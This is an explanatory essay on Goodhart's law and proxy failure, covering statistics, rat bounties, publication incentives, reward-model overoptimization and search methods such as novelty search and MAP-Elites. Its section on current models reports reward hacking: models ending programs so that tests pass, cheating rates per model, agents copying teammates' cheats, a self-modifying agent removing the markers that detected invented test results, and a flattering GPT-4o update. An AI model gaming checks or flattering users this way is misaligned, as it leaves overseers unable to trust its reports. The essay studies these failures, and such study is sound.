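People usually call this problem Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have discovered the problem first.

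The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in 2022 that overfitting and Goodhart's law are the same phenomenon. An engineer who wants a network to classify new images correctly has to train it on other images, and has to use a smooth loss because gradient descent can't optimize accuracy directly. The training images and the loss are both proxies for the real goal. At first, doing better on the proxies also means doing better on the goal, but eventually performance on the goal stops improving and often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein sees the same pattern in schools that teach to the test, and suggests borrowing remedies from machine learning, such as adding randomness.

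Sohl-Dickstein is right that the two curves look alike, and some remedies for overfitting also help when the target is wrong. For example, if the school chose its method by tossing a coin, its pupils' average writing score would be 60 instead of 50. But other remedies fail. Early stopping needs a separate measurement of the goal, and a school that watched only the grammar scores of other pupils would never see a reason to stop. A much larger network may overfit less, but it may also pursue a wrong target more effectively. He also warns against making institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals.

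Real school tests can involve both problems. In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues described an American school district that had switched to a new mathematics test. Third-graders' results fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. But when the researchers gave pupils the old test, they scored about half a year lower than pupils had when it was the official test. Much of the recovery was therefore overfitting, which a different test of the same subject could expose. If teachers took extra time for mathematics from history, no mathematics test could show what pupils had missed.

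### What a high score is worth

Even an unbiased proxy exaggerates the value of the candidates that score best on it. Suppose that

proxy score = goal value + noise

and that the goal value and the noise are independent, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate scores 4. Since the two parts have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the total on average, so the candidate's expected goal value is 2. More generally,

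expected goal value = proxy score × variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of noise)

Chen and Zimmermann's correction for stock predictors has the same form.

Selection still works here, since a candidate that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. Selection can stop working if the noise is occasionally extreme. In the last column of the table, one candidate in 1,000 has noise with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

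| Proxy score | Expected goal value, ordinary noise | Expected goal value, occasional extreme noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

A score of 8 is about 900 times as likely to come from one of the noisy candidates as from an ordinary one. With truly heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the expected goal value falls towards zero as the score rises, so the candidates with the most extreme scores are no better than ones picked at random. This happens only if the goal values have thinner tails than the noise, because otherwise an extreme score could come from an extremely good candidate.

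In 2024, Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved a related result for language models, although the reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors.

Independent noise in the proxy can waste the effort of selection, but choosing candidates that score above some threshold never gives a worse average than choosing at random. Selection can do worse than random only if the proxy works against the goal in some way, as when grammar drills take time from writing.

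Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can go wrong:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | A candidate scores 4 but has an expected value of 2 |
| Extremal | The proxy follows the goal under ordinary conditions but not at extremes | A wind gauge predicts damage well until the wind exceeds the speed it can measure |
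| Causal | Acting on the relationship changes it | A company builds so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the proxy | People breed rats to collect a bounty on rat tails |

Only the regressional variant is unavoidable, since every inexact proxy contains some error.

### A general theory of proxy failure

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared plague offered a reward for dead rats, and later for rat tails. Soon people saw tailless rats running around the city, and some residents began to farm rats. When the programme ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

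John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to introduce a general theory of proxy failure. A regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator and the residents were the agents. Pressure towards failure arises if the proxy has consequences for the agents and they can raise it in ways that do not serve the goal equally well. Such ways are more likely to exist in more complicated systems, although John and colleagues admit that nobody has rigorously tested this claim.

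The pressure does not always lead to failure. Competition can remove regulators that rely on bad proxies, and some proxies are hard to fake. Others, such as grades, become inflated but remain in use. Princeton tried to stop grade inflation, but other universities did not follow. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy.

The theory also covers agents that cannot intend anything, such as patterns of brain activity that compete for influence over behaviour. John and colleagues treat dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for the value of an action. Bursts of dopamine strengthen the neural connections behind rewarding behaviour, which normally helps a person form useful habits. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so they strengthen drug-taking even when it does harm.

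This account of how drugs create habits depends on what dopamine does, which researchers still dispute. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance* (2025), Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues measured subtle movements in mice while recording and manipulating dopamine neurons, and concluded that the neurons' activity reflected performance rather than learning. If they are right, the account may need revision.

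Peacock tails are a more disputed example. A large tail may originally have shown peahens that a male was healthy. But once most peahens prefer large tails, those that choose small-tailed males are likely to have small-tailed sons, which few females want. Tails can then keep growing even if they no longer indicate health, and even if they make males easier for predators to catch.

In a commentary published with the article, the biologist Peter Nonacs denies that this is a failure. If a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible, a large tail is an accurate proxy, because sons with large tails attract more mates. John and colleagues accept this view as valid but reply that a population on another island that never developed the preference would waste less energy on tails and be fitter on average.

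Nonacs seems right about the individual peahen. The reply replaces her goal with the welfare of the population, which she is not selecting for. Red colouring in birds is a better example, if females use it to judge a male's health, because some males have evolved feather structures that make them look more colourful without requiring more pigment.

Two other commentators raise a broader form of this objection. Tuomas Pernu points out that the dopamine system is working as it should in addiction, so the failure appears only in light of the person's long-term goals. George Ainslie notes that addictions and useful habits depend on the same reward process. He suggests calling a proxy a hijacker only if the preference it creates is temporary.

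John and colleagues answer that no goal is the "correct" one, and that a failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agents one has in mind. This is reasonable, but if researchers can choose the goal after seeing the result, they can find a failure almost anywhere. The theory is therefore more informative about cases like Hanoi, where someone stated the goal beforehand, than about natural selection, where nobody did.

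The reply also distinguishes open failure, in which a proxy is poor, from closed failure, in which optimising the proxy makes it worse. Relying more on a poor but stable proxy may still help, but if optimisation is damaging the proxy, relying on it more will tend to make the problem worse.

Mihnea Moldoveanu offers a different explanation: agents usually know more than the people who regulate them. A salesperson might earn 10 percent on the first $1 million sold in a quarter, 15 percent on the second and 20 percent on anything above that. Someone with $4 million of sales a year earns $400,000 by spreading them evenly, but $650,000 by closing them all in one quarter. Employers can fix this particular scheme, but they hire experts because experts know things that employers don't.

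John and colleagues agree that this happens but say that agents do not need to be clever for it to happen. Selection can find ways to raise the proxy even if nobody looks for them.

### How publication counts can favour weak research

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath demonstrated this in *The natural selection of bad science* (2016). They simulated 100 laboratories that tested hypotheses, of which one in ten was true. In one version, every lab detected true effects 80 percent of the time but chose its own level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. The probability of a positive result for a false hypothesis was

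0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × e)

More effort reduced this probability, but it also reduced the number of studies a lab could start.

| Per 1,000 opportunities to start a study | Careful lab (e = 75) | Careless lab (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 625 | 1,000 |
| True positive results | 50 | 80 |
| False positive results | 28 | 600 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab finds more true effects, but readers cannot tell them from the false ones. In the simulation, labs with more publications were more likely to produce new labs, which inherited their methods with small changes. Average effort fell very low, even though no simulated scientist cheated or tried to avoid work. Adding replication studies, with a heavy penalty for labs whose results failed them, slowed the decline but did not stop it.

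Florian Kohrt and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in 2023. They confirmed the main conclusions, though they found a coding error that had affected one result. But the outcome depends on the assumptions. In a 2021 model by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, labs could also spend effort on theory to identify hypotheses more likely to be true. Selection could then favour careful research even without replication.

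Evidence from real science is mixed. Smaldino and McElreath reviewed five decades of studies in the behavioural sciences and found that the average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24 percent, with no sign of improvement. Oliver Braganza, who helped develop the theory of proxy failure, says in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that people have warned about small samples since the 1960s. He suspects that selection by publication record is a major reason the problem persists.

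But competition for publications does not make weak methods inevitable. Chris Fraley and colleagues reported in 2022 that sample sizes in most of the social and personality psychology journals they studied had grown since 2011, when doubts about the field's reliability became widespread. Researchers still competed for publications during that time. The improvement is compatible with Smaldino and McElreath's argument if journals changed what they rewarded.

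Researchers may also have adapted to the new standard. Kai Sassenberg and Lara Ditrich found in 2019 that social psychologists were using larger samples, but also more online studies and more self-report questionnaires, which are cheaper but do not suit every question. So sample size may be turning into another proxy. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* notes that journals do not know which results will replicate when they accept them. Journals therefore cannot simply reward the results that will replicate.

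Inheritance is the least tested part of the model. It is much easier to show that a field has weak methods than to show that labs with weaker methods train more of the next generation's lab leaders.

### Reward models and their limits

Language models made it possible to measure a proxy and its goal side by side. Engineers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when this training goes too far.

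The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive. They called its scores the gold standard and trained smaller proxy models to imitate them. When they optimised answers against the proxy models, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving.

In the simplest method, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best one. The gold score then followed the curve

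gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and for this method d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best of 10 answers would have a gold score of 0.83 on average. The best of 150 would score 1.00, but the best of 60,000 would score only 0.66. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d × (α − β × log d).

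Larger reward models and more training comparisons improved the gold scores. This suggests that part of the problem was overfitting, since the smaller models had learned an imperfect copy of the gold standard from a limited sample. But the gold standard was a stand-in for human judgment. If people prefer flattering answers, training a reward model on more of their comparisons will make it score flattery higher more reliably.

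In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because its responses had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

### Cheating by current models

Engineers can avoid learned reward models by using tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. But passing the tests is also a proxy for solving the problem. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make tests pass without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests could fail. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

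Current models differ enormously in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan (December 2026), in "Frontier Hazard Tracker", a public record of its own safety tests, reported these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
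| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and two models from the same company have very different rates. Training models on scores therefore doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. However, Gray Swan's rates apply only to its own scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Even a rate of 0.8 percent would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million similar tasks.

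AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another, as Sumer Vaid (November 2026) found in "Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms". Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

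Poor methods spread in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation because careless labs left more successors, whereas most of Vaid's agents needed only a teammate's example to cheat. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, which suggests that the agents were not just responding to what had earned a reward. How rarely a model cheats when working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

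## Changing the task, preserving variety and replacing whole lineages

A search that has stopped improving under one score may improve again under another. A population stuck at ab could reach aB if conditions favoured B for a while. When the old conditions returned, it could climb from aB to AB, though it might also return to ab. Drift and annealing get a search off a peak by allowing steps that lower its score, whereas a change of conditions makes such a step raise the score.

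### Switching between related goals

In 2007 Nadav Kashtan, Elad Noor and Uri Alon reported that simulated evolution can reach a goal faster if the goal keeps changing. The Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals* calls this surprising, because constant readjustment ought to slow evolution down. The speed-up was largest when successive goals shared parts.

Some of the simulations evolved logic circuits. One goal was

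(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other goal had OR in place of AND. Both goals need the same two XOR parts and differ only in how they combine them. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, describe circuits that evolved while the goal switched every 20 generations. A typical one had 11 gates in three separate modules, two for the XORs and one to combine them. Under a constant goal, a typical circuit had only ten gates, but they formed a tangle with no separate parts.

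The speed-up was greater for harder goals, roughly in proportion to T^0.7, where T is the number of generations needed under a constant goal. A goal that takes ten times as long under constant conditions therefore gets about five times the speed-up, so it takes only about twice as long with switching. Switching between random goals rarely helped and usually hindered the search, because little that evolved for one goal was useful for the next.

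Kashtan and colleagues explain the speed-up with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Part of the model has two adjustable numbers, a and b. The first goal requires a + b = 1, and the second requires a − b = 1. Large values of a and b also reduce fitness slightly, by ε × (a² + b²), and the population moves up the fitness gradient.

Under the first goal alone, the population quickly reaches the line a + b = 1, where every point meets the goal. It then moves slowly along the line towards the point with the smallest penalty, a = b = 0.5, at a rate of 2ε. If the goals alternate rapidly, the population moves towards the point that satisfies both, a = 1 and b = 0, at a rate of 2 + 2ε, which is about 100 times as fast when ε = 0.01.

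The comparison is less dramatic than it looks because the slow population has already met its goal and is only lowering the penalty on its solution. The model therefore shows how switching shortens a long walk across a plateau, but it doesn't show how switching gets a population across a valley. The solution that suits both goals also has twice the minimum penalty, and if the switching stops, the population drifts back to a = b = 0.5.

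While the modular structure lasts, it helps a population adapt to some new goals. *Facilitated Variation* found that after evolution under switching goals, a single mutation could make a large, useful change in one module and barely affect the others. But this helped only with new goals related to the old ones.

### Alternating environments in bacteria

*E. coli* saves energy by keeping its genes for digesting lactose switched off when there is no lactose. A repressor protein keeps them off by binding to a stretch of DNA called the operator, and it binds less tightly when a signal molecule is present. The repressor and operator are a real example of a lock and key that have to match.

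In *Breaking evolutionary constraint with a trade-off ratchet*, de Vos, Dawid and colleagues started with one matching pair and looked for a route to another that repressed the genes about 20 times as strongly. The two pairs differed by six mutations, which can occur in 720 orders. The researchers built all 64 combinations of these mutations and measured how well each kept the genes off when the signal was absent and turned them on when it was present.

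None of the 720 orders of mutations brought an improvement at every step in either environment, and detours that undid a mutation did not help. When the environment could alternate, evolution could follow 21 percent of the orders. Many mutations that weakened the repressor's binding made repression worse but helped the cell turn on the repressed genes. One environment had three peaks and the other had 13, but no variant was a peak in both, so a population stuck at a peak in one environment could always improve through a further mutation in the other.

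This is good evidence that a route exists, but de Vos and colleagues inferred it from measurements without watching a population follow it. They also assumed that fitness rises with repression in one environment and with gene activity in the other, although they tested other assumptions in a simulation. In *Environmental changes bridge evolutionary valleys*, Steinberg and Ostermeier did evolve a gene that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. They compared four ways of changing the conditions, and the one that began by selecting for *low* resistance produced the best variants.

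The timing of the changes matters, but there is evidently no single right interval. In a simulation by de Vos and colleagues, populations crossed fitness valleys fastest when the environment changed about as often as mutations occurred. Much faster changes merged the two environments into an average that had its own obstacles, while much slower ones left populations waiting on a peak. ScienceAlert's *New evidence reveals evolution itself may actually be evolving* describes another simulation, in which populations became better at adapting only if each environment lasted long enough, ideally about 30 generations. The gene networks that Kouvaris and colleagues simulated needed tens of thousands of generations.

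Changing the environment can also hinder a search. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) simulated populations over thousands of generations in changing environments. According to the University of Vermont's *One and done not enough*, the changes helped some populations find higher peaks and hindered others.

A society that takes on new problems has to survive until it can solve them. In the model of technology by Winters and Charbonneau, a society's resources are

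problem complexity × fit − technology complexity × (1 − fit)

A society whose technology fits its problems perfectly, with both at a complexity of 20, has 20 units of resources. If its problems suddenly grow to a complexity of 40, the fit is at most 0.5 and its resources fall to 10. They would rise to 40 if its technology caught up, but further change requires resources, and the society now has fewer available for catching up.

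### Rewarding novelty

A search can also keep moving if it rewards candidates for being different. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze. The usual score is how close the robot ends up to the exit. Their harder maze was deceptive because a dead end lay close to the exit, while the real route first led away from the exit. Robots that scored well collected in the dead end.

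Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit. It scored each robot by

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

where the d's are the distances from the robot's final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, both current ones and a stored sample of past ones. The dead end scores well when the first robot reaches it, but after many robots have stopped there, it is worth almost nothing. New robots then have to go somewhere else, and eventually one of them finds the exit.

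Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40. But when the researchers opened a gap in the outer wall, both methods almost always failed. Robots could now be novel by wandering further and further into the empty space outside. Novelty search had worked well partly because the walls limited where robots could go, and because the researchers measured novelty by comparing final positions, which are what matter in a maze.

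### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps the ordinary score but limits which candidates compete. The designer chooses a few features that describe a candidate, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy the candidate in it.
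2. Change the copy slightly.
3. Measure the copy's score and features.
4. Put it in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score.

The trapped population at ab shows why this helps. Suppose the feature is the number of capital letters, which gives three cells. The program starts with ab, and its first change produces Ab or aB. Either would lose to ab in open competition, but it has a cell to itself and survives. From then on, each trial has a 1 in 4 chance of producing AB, because the program has to pick the right cell and then change the right gene. On average, it takes a total of five trials to find AB.

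Whether this works depends on the choice of features. If the feature were unrelated to A and B, all four variants could fall into one cell, and ab would beat its neighbours as before. Adding features makes a useful stepping stone more likely to survive, but the grid grows quickly. With ten values per feature, two features produce 100 cells and six produce a million.

A full grid can be useful in itself. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, which differed in how much each leg touched the ground. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried a few promising gaits from the collection and, in under two minutes, found one that worked. Building the collection had taken about 40 million simulated trials.

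### Programs that evolve programs

Random changes to a computer program usually break it, which long limited this kind of search. Language models can now propose changes that make sense. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows a model some earlier programs and their scores, asks for an improvement and tests the result automatically. It stores programs in a database that combines ideas from MAP-Elites with separate populations that occasionally exchange members. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. In DeepMind's tests, the system did worse when it always started from the original program instead of building on the programs it had found.

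The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the idea to an AI agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of every working version. To choose which version to modify next, it favours those with high scores and those that have few descendants so far. The researchers also ran it with one part removed at a time and compared the results on a benchmark of real software bugs:

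| Version | Approximate share of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% |
| Full system | 50% |
| No archive, always modifies the newest agent | 23% |
| Archive, but the agent that makes the changes never improves | 39% |

Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so the archive seems to have helped the search get past a temporary drop in performance. However, the version without an archive is a weak baseline, because one bad change can spoil everything that follows. A fairer test would compare the archive with a system that always modified the best agent so far, which would not have this problem. A run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, so repeating the experiment often enough to rule out luck is expensive.

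An archive does not protect against a flawed scoring method either. When the researchers asked the system to stop an agent from inventing the results of tests it had not run, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented results.

Two systems from 2026 change more than the program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues also let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training the language model while it worked on a single problem, and rewarded it mainly for its best attempts instead of its average. This would severely overfit a model meant for general use, but it does no harm here because the researchers want one good solution and can discard the model afterwards.

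### Same picture, different insides

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in 2025 that the way a search reaches a solution affects the solution's internal structure. Their evidence came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network drew each picture, and visitors often arrived at something recognisable, such as a skull, without aiming for it.

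Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. These networks produced nearly identical output but had a different internal structure. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye and leave the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, changing one weight usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. The researchers call the trained network's structure "fractured" and "entangled", and suggest that large AI models may have the same defect, which could make them worse at generalising and at learning new things.

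The difference inside these networks is striking, but it is weak evidence about large models. Each trained network learned a single picture, so its training didn't reward representing a mouth as a separate part. A language model learns from widely varied text, and reusing the same parts for many purposes should often lower its loss. The Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, and people chose them at every step. Visitors may have preferred pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways, which would favour well-organised networks.

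Gradient descent itself may not cause the fractures. The population in Kashtan and colleagues' solvable model also follows a slope, and it settles on a non-modular solution when there is one goal and a modular solution when there are two. A better test would be to train networks by gradient descent on many related pictures, such as skulls with open and closed mouths, and check whether the fractures remain.

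### Replacing whole lineages

Selection among firms, species or groups can remove those whose internal search has gone wrong. About half of new American businesses close within five years. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones, while existing shops hardly improved. In their earlier work on manufacturing, they attributed only about a quarter of productivity growth over ten years to entry and exit, so much more of the improvement evidently came from within existing factories.

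Many of the new shops belonged to national chains, which were copying a format that already worked. Bankruptcy can therefore remove a firm stuck with an old method without anyone persuading its managers to change, but it cannot remove a mistake that all firms share. If every office uses QWERTY keyboards, closing one office does not help the Dvorak layout spread.

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey set up this kind of selection in bacteria. The species they used can form a mat on the surface of its liquid by producing cellulose, and mutations can switch this ability on or off. The researchers kept four populations of eight lineages each. In every round, each lineage had a few days to evolve from its current form into the other. If it failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage.

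In one population, a seven-letter stretch of DNA in a regulatory gene began to gain and lose copies easily. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra copy garbled the gene and made the cells form mats. Losing the copy reversed the change. The rate of these mutations eventually rose about 10,000-fold. As they became the main way cells switched between forming mats and not forming them, failures fell from 26 to 10 percent per round.

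Selection among individual cells cannot favour a trait for its future benefits, but selection among lineages could favour this ability, because lineages that switched unreliably died out. The conditions were favourable, though, since the same two challenges kept returning and the researchers enforced the replacement of lineages. Two other populations adapted more crudely, by losing the ability to repair their DNA, which raised mutation rates throughout the genome more than 300-fold.

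All eight lineages in the fourth population died out in round 48. If each lineage had an independent 26 percent chance of failing, all eight would fail together about once in 48,000 rounds. The lineages probably either failed more often than that or shared a weakness. Replacement makes shared weaknesses more likely, because each failed lineage is replaced with a copy of a survivor.

A milder form of lineage selection can occur within a single population. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains in Lenski's long-running *E. coli* experiment had the greatest potential for further adaptation, even though they were less fit early on than strains that later died out. In 2025, Wenyi Wang and colleagues applied the same lesson to AI agents that rewrite themselves. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, because the researchers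 found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how much its line would improve.

Local extinction can also work like a change of goal. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated circuits evolved in four places. With the same goal everywhere and no extinctions, they became compact but not modular. With different but related goals and occasional extinctions, they became modular. The circuits that refilled an empty place faced a new goal there.

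### Why selection among units is slow

Asexual species show how far this kind of selection can lag behind selection among individuals. Only about one animal species in a thousand reproduces entirely without sex, and most of those have close sexual relatives. This suggests that asexual lineages seldom last long. They accumulate harmful mutations and lack the benefits of recombination.

Yet an asexual female can start with a large advantage, because if she produces no sons, her line may grow up to twice as fast as its sexual competitors. A type that doubles its numbers relative to its rivals every generation can go from one in a million to half the population in about 20 generations. Accumulated mutations may take thousands of generations to destroy the asexual line. By then the sexual form may be gone from that species, and sex would then survive only in other species.

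The evidence that asexual lineages die out early is not conclusive. Bdelloid rotifers, tiny freshwater animals, have apparently gone without ordinary sex for tens of millions of years. In 2009 Tanja Schwander and Bernard Crespi pointed out that asexual lineages could look young and scattered even if they died out no faster than sexual ones, because new ones keep arising and few become large groups.

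Selection among units therefore needs many units that differ and fail separately. Each failure also destroys much that worked, such as a bankrupt firm's skills or an extinct species' useful genes. Engineers can reduce this waste by copying what they want to keep. Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains many neural networks at once and periodically replaces the worst with slightly changed copies of the best, altering the copies' settings. The method resembles resetting idle units within a single network, but the engineer has to pay to train many networks.

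### The no-free-lunch theorem

No remedy can help on every landscape. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all search methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well when averaged over all possible landscapes.

Suppose that the variants ab, Ab, aB and AB can each score 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible landscapes. A search tests ab and finds a 1. Eight landscapes fit that result. Ab, which is one change away, scores 1 in four of them, and so does AB, which is two changes away, so the success at ab doesn't help the search choose what to test next. Any method that tests two different variants finds a 1 in 12 of the 16 landscapes, whether it climbs, jumps at random or moves away from success.

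The theorem assumes that every landscape is equally likely. On most of these landscapes, neighbours have unrelated scores, as in the House of Cards model. Real landscapes, such as DHFR's, are usually smoother, so a search that stays near good variants has an advantage. The theorem also counts only trials, not the computing needed to choose them. In 2005 Wolpert and Macready showed that it does not cover some searches in which candidates compete against one another, such as programs that learn a game by playing themselves.

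No method can beat the others on every landscape, because an advantage on some has to come with a disadvantage on others. If Lehman and Stanley had removed the walls between the robots and the exit in their maze, rewarding closeness to the exit would have led the robots almost straight there, while novelty search would still have spent many of its trials exploring the corners.
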